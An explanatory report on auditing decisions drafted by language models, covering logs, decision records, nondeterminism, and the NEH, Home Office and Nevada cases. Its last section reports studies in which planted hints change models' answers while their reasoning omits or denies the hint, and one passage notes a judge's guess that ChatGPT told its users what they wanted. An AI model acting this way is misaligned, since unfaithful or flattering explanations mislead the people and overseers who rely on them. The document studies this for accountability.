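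For federal agencies, the administrative record is the material the agency had before it when it decided. Brandes cites *Camp v Pitts* (1973), in which the Supreme Court told judges to review the existing record, not a new one made in court. If the explanation is too thin to review, the agency must elaborate on its original reasons. But American courts often treat internal drafts and deliberations as outside the record, as a federal appeals court did in *Oceana v Ross* (2019). An agency could put a prompt and a generated draft in that category. The judge would then see the doctor's letter and the signed refusal but nothing from in between. A challenger would have a better argument if the model had summarised the file, because the official would have relied on the summary as evidence.

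Canada's directive requires federal departments to document the decisions their systems make or support, and to publish an impact assessment. Departments that license proprietary software must also obtain and keep every released version, and secure the right to test the software. They can keep versions that a supplier hands over, but companies that sell access to their largest models generally don't provide the parameters.

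The UK standard is a template for a public register. Central government departments and some of their agencies must describe tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Each entry covers the tool's purpose, owner, data, model and risks, and the role of the humans who use it. The Home Office's two asylum tools do not appear in the register. Councils can take part voluntarily. An entry would help Ms Marsh discover that her council used a model, but it would contain nothing about her case. If the supplier changed the model, the entry could also go out of date without anyone at the council noticing.

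### A history of the system

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single chronological log covering a model's training, testing, approval, deployment and use. In its example, a bank's mortgage chatbot recommended an unsuitable product, and months later the bank's investigators need to know which version was running, with which instructions and settings, and who had approved it. Firms often have this information, but it is scattered across emails, configuration files and engineers' tools.

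Every entry in the proposed log has the same core fields. The right-hand column shows what the council's log might contain for the officer's request for a draft.

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | Unique label for the entry | 88214 |
| timestamp | When the event happened | 14 April, 10:54:07 |
| system | Software that reported it | Housing drafting tool |
| actor | Person or program that acted | Officer 14 |
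| event_type | Kind of event | Request to the model |
| model_id | Exact model | Supplier's version of 3 February |
| dataset_id | Dataset involved, if any | None |
| deployment_id | Particular installation | Housing team, live service |
| details | Anything else about the event | Hash and length of the prompt |
| prev_hash | Hash of the previous entry | 9c1f… |
| curr_hash | Hash of this entry | e07a… |
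| sig | Optional digital signature | Records office |

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a text of any length. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different hash. In the proposed log, the hash of entry n depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where SHA-256 is the name of the formula. If somebody later edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 41, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the break.

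But someone who controls the entire log could edit entry 40 and recompute every later hash, or delete the last few entries. The chain protects against this only if an outsider holds a recent hash to compare. Ojewale and colleagues allow for signatures and sending hashes to an external timestamping service, but their demonstration software includes only the basic chain. A council could email the latest hash to its external auditor every night.

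The log also has entries that people write. An approval authorises something, such as a new version going live. A risk waiver permits an exception to the normal controls, and an attestation is a formal statement, such as that the council has the right to use certain data. Each entry records the person responsible, their reasons, what the entry applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents. An auditor could use these entries to check whether anybody had approved the tool for drafting refusals, or only for summarising files.

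Ms Marsh would get less from it. The core fields have no place for a case number, the rule applied or the grounds of the decision, so the council would have to add them under "details". To protect privacy, the demonstration software also stores hashes of requests and answers instead of the full text, with an optional short preview. A reviewer can use a hash to check that a saved prompt is unaltered, but not to recover a lost one. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of events does not establish what caused what.

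### A record of the decision

Brandes examines what information a reader needs to explain an individual decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. Brandes removes one piece of information at a time and checks which of these tasks the reader can no longer do. The test identifies ten questions whose answers the reader needs.

To explain a decision, the reader needs to know who claimed what (question 1), why the answer was not already obvious (2), and what material the decision-maker considered (3). The reader also needs to know who decided (4), which rule they applied and how (5), and what resulted, including where and for how long the result holds (6). To avoid reading too much into the result, the reader needs to know what it does not establish (7) and what must stay true for it to hold (8). Anyone who wants to repeat the decision needs to know whether that is possible and which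 parts can't be repeated (9). Anyone who wants to challenge it needs to know where to send the challenge and what grounds are allowed (10).

Brandes tried the questions on dataset labels, image licences and changes to clinical trial entries, so using them for housing is an adaptation. Brandes does not claim that a sufficient record satisfies any legal duty. The record below covers all ten questions and adds the technical details needed when a language model is used. In this example, the officer pasted the GP's letter but never read it.

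| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and times | H-2217. Draft requested 14 April, 10:54. Decision signed 10:58. Record written 11:05 |
| 1. Claim | Ms Marsh says she is homeless, that damp made the flat unsuitable for her son, and that the council owes her long-term housing |
| 2. Why it needed a decision | She ended the tenancy herself, but whether she could reasonably have stayed is a matter of judgement |
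| 3. Material | Application form, GP's letter about the boy's asthma, housing rules (version 6) and the model's draft, all attached. No inspection report consulted |
| Prompt | Full text attached, including the software's standing instructions and the officer's remark that she seems to have left on purpose |
| Model and settings | Supplier's version of 3 February; temperature 1; no control over the random numbers; no search tools. One draft requested, none discarded |
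| Output | Full text attached: "Refuse" and one paragraph. The supplier returned no reasoning text |
| Human action | D. Hale read the form and the draft, did not read the GP's letter, and changed nothing |
| 4. Who decided | D. Hale, housing officer, under powers the council delegated to him |
| 5. Rule and application | Rule 12 denies long-term housing to anyone who deliberately left a home they could reasonably have stayed in. She left by choice and the damp was tolerable. The asthma played no part in the assessment |
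| 6. Result | Long-term housing refused on this application, from 14 April |
| 7. What this does not establish | That the flat was safe for the boy, or that a new application would fail |
| 8. What it depends on | She was free to stay in the flat, and version 6 of the rules was in force |
| 9. Can anyone repeat it? | Not exactly. A reader can apply rule 12 to the attached papers. The model may produce a different draft, and nobody can rerun the officer's judgement |
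| 10. Challenge | Write to the reviews team within 21 days. Grounds include overlooked evidence and factual mistakes |
| Storage | Keep until every time limit for a challenge has passed. Auditor holds a hash of this record |

The record lists the draft as part of the material and the officer as the person who decided. Brandes recommends separating the two whenever a model contributes, because someone then has to write down who adopted the output and under which rule.

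An adviser could use this record to win Ms Marsh a review in an afternoon, because it shows that nobody considered the asthma. Few officers would write such an entry. A conscientious officer would see the blank field and go back to read the letter, which may be the format's main benefit, but another might claim to have read everything without doing so.

Automatic checks can catch blanks, evidence dated after the decision, and records written more than 24 hours later, but they can't catch a lie in a record that has none of these faults. When Brandes altered a true record to turn a dissenting vote into agreement, the false version passed every check. To find such a lie, a reviewer needs evidence that the decision-maker did not write, such as a document system's log showing that nobody opened a GP's letter. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting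 or falsifying records, including one account of staff changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

Empty wording is probably a more common problem. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory box for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small and a language model did the initial coding, but the result is plausible because people often enter filler in compulsory form fields.

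### Why a saved prompt may give a different answer

Suppose Ms Marsh's solicitor doubts that the model wrote "Refuse" and asks the council to run the saved prompt again. The model might produce "Grant", even if the record is accurate.

Sampling is the simplest reason that the same prompt can produce different answers. The software makes its random choices with a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that two runs will match token for token if the model, prompt, settings, random numbers and arithmetic all match. Some commercial services let customers set a seed but promise only their best efforts to repeat an answer.

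The council could instead set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. That removes the deliberate randomness but can still leave differences, because computers round numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example in which 10²⁰ is a one followed by twenty zeros:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

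In the first sum, the computer can't store enough digits to keep the 0.1 next to such a large number, so it drops the 0.1. The order of addition therefore changes the answer.

The order in which a computer adds numbers could change a decision. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates the score for "Refuse" by adding 1.00 and four copies of 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00 at each step, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.016, and the total of 1.016 rounds to 1.02. If "Grant" scores 1.01, it wins in the first case and loses in the second.

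Real models use more digits, but they also do far more additions, and the order of those additions can depend on other customers' requests. A server usually processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the hardware splits up its sums. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a finding by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that changing server load is the main reason nearly all such services give varying answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes prompts that produce one text when run alone and another when run in a batch, and attributes the difference to near-ties between the two leading tokens.

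In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large open-weight model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The lab got 80 different completions, a count that Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) also reports. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and further differences followed. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 completions matched.

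Whether the model wrote "Queens" had no important consequences, but it would matter a great deal if rounding decided between "Refuse" and "Grant" when they were nearly tied. The experiment doesn't show how often such near-ties arise in real decisions. Rounding is very unlikely to change the output when "Refuse" has a probability of 0.99.

Exact repetition is therefore possible, but it slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the lab's baseline version loses about 61.5% of throughput, while Morph, which sells a code-editing model, reports an overhead of about 34%. The lower figure probably comes from better-optimised software. A council that drafts a few thousand letters a year on its own machines could tolerate either slowdown, but a council that rents a model has to accept whatever arithmetic the supplier uses.

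Rounding can also change the output even when the seed is saved. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines small shifts in token probabilities, which matter when the temperature is above zero. Suppose the seed produces the random number 0.70003, and the software picks "Refuse" if that number is below the probability of "Refuse" and "Grant" otherwise. The software picks "Grant" if the probability of "Refuse" is 0.70000, but "Refuse" if rounding raises that probability to 0.70010.

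Changes to the system cause larger differences. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a supplier can update the model or other parts of the system around it. Customers can often request a model by a general product name, which may lead to a newer model next month, or by a specific dated version. If the council's software used the general name, its record might not show which model answered. Recording the dated version helps until the supplier retires it, and commercial models often last only a year or two. A lender could still be within its 25-month record-keeping period when the model that assessed an applicant is no longer available. An organisation can avoid this by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model and the software that runs it.

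The prompt may have changed too. If the tool looked up the housing rules on the council's intranet, rerunning it in October would use October's rules. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the assembled text that the model received and any search results, so that a later run uses the same material.

A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that the council falsified its record. But if fifty reruns of the same version all produced "Grant", the solicitor would have good reason to suspect that the saved prompt was missing something, such as a remark by the officer. Even a perfect rerun would confirm only the output, not what the officer did with it.

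### Reasoning that the council never receives

A council that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI can save at most a summary of the model's chain of thought. Google has also provided summaries for its Gemini models.

The record therefore lacks part of the text that led to "Refuse". Suppose the hidden reasoning included "the officer thinks she left on purpose, so refuse", and this was summarised as "considered the circumstances of departure". The summary would be accurate in a way, but it would omit the phrase Ms Marsh most needed, and her council couldn't compare the summary with the hidden reasoning.

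Some services return the reasoning in encrypted form so that a conversation can continue later. The council could file the encrypted block, but only the supplier could read it, and the supplier may not be able to do so years later. A contract could require the supplier to preserve the text and release it to a court. A council that can't get such a term should at least record that the system produced reasoning the council never received, so that no reviewer mistakes a summary for the original. Even the original might not reveal the real causes of the refusal.

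### How much to keep

Text takes little storage. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so a council with 5,000 applications a year would need around 200 megabytes, less than many phone videos. Saving the probability of every possible token at each step would take far more space, and most reviewers could manage without it. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, at four bytes per probability, a single 400-token letter would need about 200 megabytes.

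The larger problems with logging are the staff time it takes and the risk to privacy. Ojewale and colleagues warn that busy systems can generate millions of entries, which nobody can review without tools that search and summarise them. They also worry that employers will use logs to watch their staff, and that logs will fill up with personal information. Ms Marsh's prompt contains a child's medical history. Full logging could leave copies of it in the case file, the council's log and the supplier's log, and it could leak from any of them.

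Ojewale and colleagues therefore recommend favouring metadata over raw text, with redaction where necessary. That is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections, but it would remove too much for decisions like Ms Marsh's, because the officer's remark exists only in the prompt. Hashes don't fully solve the privacy problem either, because the hash of a short, guessable entry can reveal its contents. Anyone can hash "asthma: yes" and "asthma: no" and see which matches.

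A better compromise would be to keep one full copy of the prompt and output in the case file, restrict who can open it, record each time someone does, and put only a reference and a hash in the system's log. Data protection law in Britain and the EU doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it, but they have a good reason to keep it while someone can still challenge the decision. The council could delete the full text once the time limits for a review, a court appeal and an ombudsman complaint had passed. It could suspend deletion as soon as Ms Marsh challenged the refusal, much as Regulation B requires of a lender that knows it is under investigation.

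## What has happened when generated reasons were examined from outside?

Ms Marsh's case is fictional, but outsiders have examined generated text in real ones. In a case about cancelled research grants, an American judge read the prompt, the answers, and sworn testimony from the people who used them. A British campaign group investigating asylum decisions had to rely mostly on ministers' replies. In Nevada, reporters and legislators have been asking about a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment benefits.

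### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, books, archives and films. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 NEH grant holders received letters terminating their grants, which were worth over $100 million in total. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders sued. Judge Colleen McMahon decided their cases in May 2026, and the facts below come mainly from her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

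In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) responded by rating every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and related subjects. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived at the NEH from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body Trump had created. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and made a spreadsheet with categories called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

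Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had marked N/A. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* also quotes an instruction not to use the phrase "this initiative", but the judge's version does not include that instruction. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

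Many of the answers were strange. One project examined how the plastics industry had persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics, and added "#DEI". Nothing in the explanation concerns diversity, equity or inclusion. The answer was also nearly 180 characters long, about 50% over the limit. ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for a plan to digitise books with movable flaps, giving the reason as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

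Other answers at least cited real features of the projects. For a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California, ChatGPT cited "underrepresented voices". But Congress had specifically told the agency to support work on minority cultures, so this was a reason to fund the project.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests what its users wanted and had supplied it. Her ruling did not depend on this guess. She also offered a simpler explanation, that Fox had asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI. Most humanities projects have some connection to culture, history or identity.

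Fox combined the answers with the staff ratings in spreadsheets that had a column headed "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the spreadsheets without learning that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. On 1 April he told Fox by email that a grant should continue wherever the rationale itself made clear that the project had no DEI component, and added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the termination letters from an account outside the agency, with McDonald's typed signature.

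The letters contained none of the generated rationales. They said that the grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that the agency was redirecting money to further the president's agenda. They also claimed that each grant failed to comply with its terms, although DOGE had never checked compliance. A grant holder who believed the letter would have looked for a breach that nobody had found. She could not have disputed the label in the spreadsheet because she did not know it existed.

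The rationales may not have caused many of the terminations either. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, and McDonald's email implies that the cancellation list included projects whose rationales showed no link to DEI. If grants marked "No" were cancelled too, a "Yes" probably wasn't the reason for cancelling the others. The judge found that DOGE had also selected grants because the previous administration had awarded them.

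### How the evidence came out

The government initially produced 27 documents as the full record of the decision. All came from the NEH, and none explained how the grants were chosen or mentioned generative AI. In December 2025 the judge ruled that the record was incomplete because it had to include whatever the real decision-makers had considered. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a summary of one of the two lawsuits, the missing material included a shared spreadsheet central to the review.

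The government handed over about 3,700 more documents in January 2026. It withheld another 96 as privileged until the judge ordered it to release them. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and another senior NEH official under oath.

Some evidence had probably been lost by then. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, which covers the other lawsuit, the plaintiffs accused Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald of conducting official business on the messaging app Signal without preserving it. McDonald testified that he had set his messages to delete automatically within days. The prompt survived because it was in a spreadsheet with the answers, apparently more by luck than by policy.

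The additional evidence changed the result on at least one claim. In July 2025, before any of it had emerged, the judge thought the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech but had not shown that they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority. Ten months later they won on both. On authority, she was persuaded mostly by ordinary evidence of who had overruled whom, such as Cavanaugh's testimony that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation, and did not need an account of how ChatGPT works.

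### What the judge decided

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. First, the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had withdrawn money from private scholars over the viewpoint it saw in their work. Second, they violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee, because DOGE had classified projects by characteristics such as race, sex and religion without a legitimate reason. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* notes that DOGE's keyword searches included "Indigenous" and "Gay" but not "white" or "heterosexual". Third, Congress had never given DOGE authority to terminate the agency's grants.

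The judge did not hold that the government had broken a duty to explain itself. The plaintiffs had also argued that the grant terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute the Supreme Court applied in *State Farm*. But recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether a court like hers could hear that kind of claim about grants. She left the claim undecided because winning it would have gained the plaintiffs nothing more. The case is therefore weak support for the argument that a rationale generated by ChatGPT is legally inadequate, even though the judge clearly thought these rationales were poor.

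The ruling is more useful on responsibility. The government suggested that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. The judge replied, in a passage that SDNY Blog quotes, "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, but the same argument would apply to a council that pasted an officer's suspicion into a prompt and then blamed the software for the refusal.

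The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the Constitutional Accountability Center lists the case as under consideration there. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gave that appeal an argument date of 29 May.

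### The Home Office's asylum tools

Nobody outside the UK Home Office has had comparable access to its tools for summarising asylum interviews and searching its policy information on claimants' home countries. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office gave the search tool to all its asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool to all caseworkers from April 2026.

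The Home Office has refused to release the prompts for its summary tool, so outsiders know only in outline what it tells the tool to do. The wording could matter a great deal. Telling the tool to look for inconsistencies would produce a very different summary of an interview from telling it to report the main events, and an official who read a summary of inconsistencies might start out doubting the claimant.

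The best evidence about what the tool returns is the Home Office's own evaluation of the pilot, published in April 2025. It found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or had information missing. The Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot. Even so, 23% of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries, and 5% lacked confidence in the accuracy of the search tool.

Removing the bad summaries was a sensible precaution in a trial, but it makes the trial a poor guide to ordinary use, where officials now receive whatever the tool produces. Open Rights Group found that spot checks since the pilot had shown a higher error rate. If the rate were still 9%, about 900 of 10,000 summaries would be faulty. By checking 0.3% of the summaries, the Home Office's subject experts would read 30 and could expect to find two or three faulty ones.

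The 0.3% figure includes only the experts' checks. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript might also notice that the summary has left out an arrest or put it in the wrong year. But the summary was introduced to save caseworkers time, and it saves less the more carefully they read the transcript.

The claimant is in some ways the best person to check the summary, because she knows what she said. She could compare it with the transcript and find an omission without any technical knowledge. But she would first have to know the summary exists, and the Home Office doesn't tell claimants.

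Two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, helped Open Rights Group press for more information. Between March and August 2026 they tabled eleven written questions and wrote two letters to the minister. The group also drew on six responses to freedom of information requests. The Home Office's account of how it uses the tools comes largely from these answers and two ministerial letters. Open Rights Group says the answers and letters conflict on what training caseworkers receive, how mature the tools are and what testing they have undergone. The department released its data protection assessments with parts blacked out, and it has no plans for an independent audit.

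Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it had no reason to present the replies generously, but the most damaging figures came from the Home Office itself. A legal opinion that the group commissioned concluded in March 2026 that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully by not following the government's guidance on AI, and that it might be breaching data protection law if claimants can't correct inaccurate summaries. The opinion isn't binding, and the Home Office released the summary tool more widely the following month. The group now wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and the official borders inspector to examine them.

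### Nevada's unemployment appeals

An argument in Nevada also centres on the tension between checking and speed. When the state's employment agency refuses somebody unemployment benefits, that person can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears the evidence and writes a decision. The pandemic left the agency with a huge backlog of appeals, and in 2024 it contracted with Google for a tool to draft the decisions.

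In the procedure that Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes, the hearing takes place on Zoom and the software transcribes it. The model compares the transcript with the law and similar cases and recommends a decision, which the referee verifies. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the agency planned to use an existing model rather than train a new one. Before writing, the model would look up passages in a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

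*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) reported an estimate that Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals would cut the time needed for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The launch was then delayed because the tool wasn't accurate enough, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026). In the agency's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not use all the documents in the case. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, said his staff had fixed both problems. The total price had reached $2.6 million, of which the agency had spent about $1.1 million.

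The time saving had also shrunk. The agency now estimated that an appeal took from ten minutes to several hours without AI, and that a referee would need 10 to 30 minutes to check a draft the tool produced in five. A three-hour case would therefore take 15 to 35 minutes with the tool, still a large saving if the referee checks the draft properly, but a ten-minute case would take longer than before. Skip Daly, a state senator, doubted the efficiency claims for this reason and also worried that staff would get comfortable with the tool and start to rely on it.

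Google's contract requires a 90% success rate, with success meaning that state workers judge the decision correct. This standard apparently covers only the result, not the reasons, so a draft that rightly denied benefits but cited the wrong law might still count as a success. It also leaves the referee to catch errors in up to one draft in ten. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents for The Nevada Independent. He thought that Google's platform was secure but that the people checking the drafts might trust them too much.

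In March the agency expected to start using the tool within weeks. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column, treats it as already in use and objects that claimants may not know about it and can't opt out. Dina Neal, another state senator, plans to bring back a failed AI oversight bill in 2027. The contract and the tests on old appeals can't show how well the referees check drafts. To judge this, an outsider would need to know how often the referees change a draft and what they change.

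### Why a mistake about the facts may survive

A referee's ruling can be hard to overturn. American courts that review benefits decisions generally don't hear the evidence again. They decide questions of law for themselves but accept the agency's findings of fact if some reasonable evidence supports them. Judges defer partly because the referee heard the witnesses and could better decide whom to believe.

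Suppose an employer testifies that a worker missed three shifts without warning. The worker replies that he texted his supervisor each time, and he files screenshots. The model overlooks the screenshots and drafts a finding that he gave no notice, and the referee signs it. A court could well let the finding stand because the employer's testimony supports it. The court would be deferring to the referee's judgement of the witnesses even if the referee never compared their accounts.

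Of the two faults found in Nevada's tests, missing a document is therefore more likely to survive in a real ruling than relying on the wrong law, which a judge can correct. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* warns that courts may be unable to overturn rulings based on an AI's mistake. That is too broad, because courts do correct legal errors, and the worker could also argue that ignoring his evidence altogether was a legal error. But he would have to show that the referee had ignored it. Without the draft and a record of what the referee opened, his only evidence might be a fluent ruling that doesn't mention his screenshots.

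### Federal regulations

SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of an August Bloomberg article, reports similar worries about regulations. Former federal officials warned that courts may overturn government actions in which AI played a part. In the digest's examples, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each public commenter on a proposed rule supports it, opposes it or is neutral, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment.

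The article presents the difficulty as a conflict between the law, which requires reasoned decisions, and AI systems, whose conclusions are mostly impossible to trace. The humanities case suggests that this isn't the main danger, since the judge reached her decision without tracing anything inside ChatGPT. The greater risk is probably that an agency will miss an important point in a comment. If a tool labels a hospital's detailed objection as neutral and no official reads it, the agency may adopt the rule without answering the objection, the kind of failure condemned in *State Farm*. Challengers could at least discover the omission, because agencies normally publish the comments they receive.

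### How far three cases go

In all three cases, people found mistakes by comparing the generated text with something else, such as a grant description, an interview transcript or the law. How much they could find depended on their legal powers. The judge could order the government to produce its spreadsheets and make officials testify, while the MPs could only ask. A claimant who doesn't know that a model was involved wouldn't know to ask.

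This evidence does not show how often generated reasons are wrong. The humanities case reached court because DOGE cancelled more than a thousand grants at once and national organisations could pay for a long lawsuit. A council that uses a model carefully, or one that makes a single bad decision about someone without a lawyer, is much less likely to attract attention. There is also no equivalent figure for human officials to compare with the Home Office's 9%. Officials leave things out of summaries too, and if they did so in 15% of cases, the tool would be an improvement.

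The cases also leave open why the models produced the reasons they did. The judge had to guess, even with the prompt, over a thousand answers and Fox's testimony. Her guess could still be tested, because the prompt and the grant descriptions survive. A tester could remove the words "at all" from the prompt, or ask why each project does not relate to DEI, and count how many answers change. However, the version of ChatGPT that Fox used in March 2025 may no longer be available, and a newer one might not answer "Yes" for the project on the history of plastics.

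## Do a model's stated reasons match what caused its output?

Researchers can rarely observe the full cause of a language model's output, so they can't compare that cause with the model's stated reasons. Instead, they set up tests where they know at least something about the cause. They may plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. They may cut short or corrupt the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. They may also ask a question and its opposite, then check whether the two explanations are consistent.

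Most of these experiments use exam questions, because a computer can mark thousands of them. Most also examine the chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer and which may therefore have helped to cause it. Ms Marsh's paragraph of reasons came after the word "Refuse", so it can't have helped to cause that answer.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose that position even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

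In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they saw none.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models. Suppose a model answers B to a four-option question. Young picks one of the wrong options at random, say D, and asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now answers D, Young counts the hint as having influenced it. If it stays with B or moves to C, Young excludes the run because there is no influence to acknowledge. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then reads the reasoning in the remaining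 runs and judges whether it relied on the hint.

With 498 questions, 12 models and five kinds of written hint, there were 29,880 hinted runs. The answer moved to the hinted option in 10,276 of them, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those:

7,161 ÷ 10,276 = 69.7%.

In the other 3,115 cases, the answer changed and the model's reasoning justified it on other grounds. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied with the kind of hint.

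| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The housing officer's remark that Ms Marsh seems to have left on purpose is most like the professor's opinion. Nobody has shown that the same rate applies to housing files, but if it did, the model's reasoning would leave out such a remark in nearly half the cases where the remark changed the result.

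These percentages are less reliable than they seem because Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Some answers may therefore have changed to the hinted option by chance, and in those cases it was correct that the stated reasoning did not credit the hint.

A bigger problem is deciding what counts as acknowledgement. Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It gave an acknowledgement rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% for that hint from Claude Sonnet 4. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then claims to work out the answer independently would pass a phrase search, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint might fail it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one method and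 seventh under the other, although Young says the model ranking is stable across the two.

Studies differ widely on how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges the hints that influence its answers. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39%, Young found 74.8%, and Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues, found 59%. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to using more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. An acknowledgement rate is hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

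Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select one option, so the answers may have omitted the hint simply because they were brief. Under either explanation, Ms Marsh's letter may not reveal what influenced the model, because it consists of answer text. A council that rents its model may never receive the reasoning.

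### Influences buried in the file

The officer's remark appeared directly in the prompt. A more elaborate housing tool might fetch the case file itself and find an email in which a colleague complains about Ms Marsh. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' reasoning discloses the influence of that sort of material as reliably as it does for material in the prompt.

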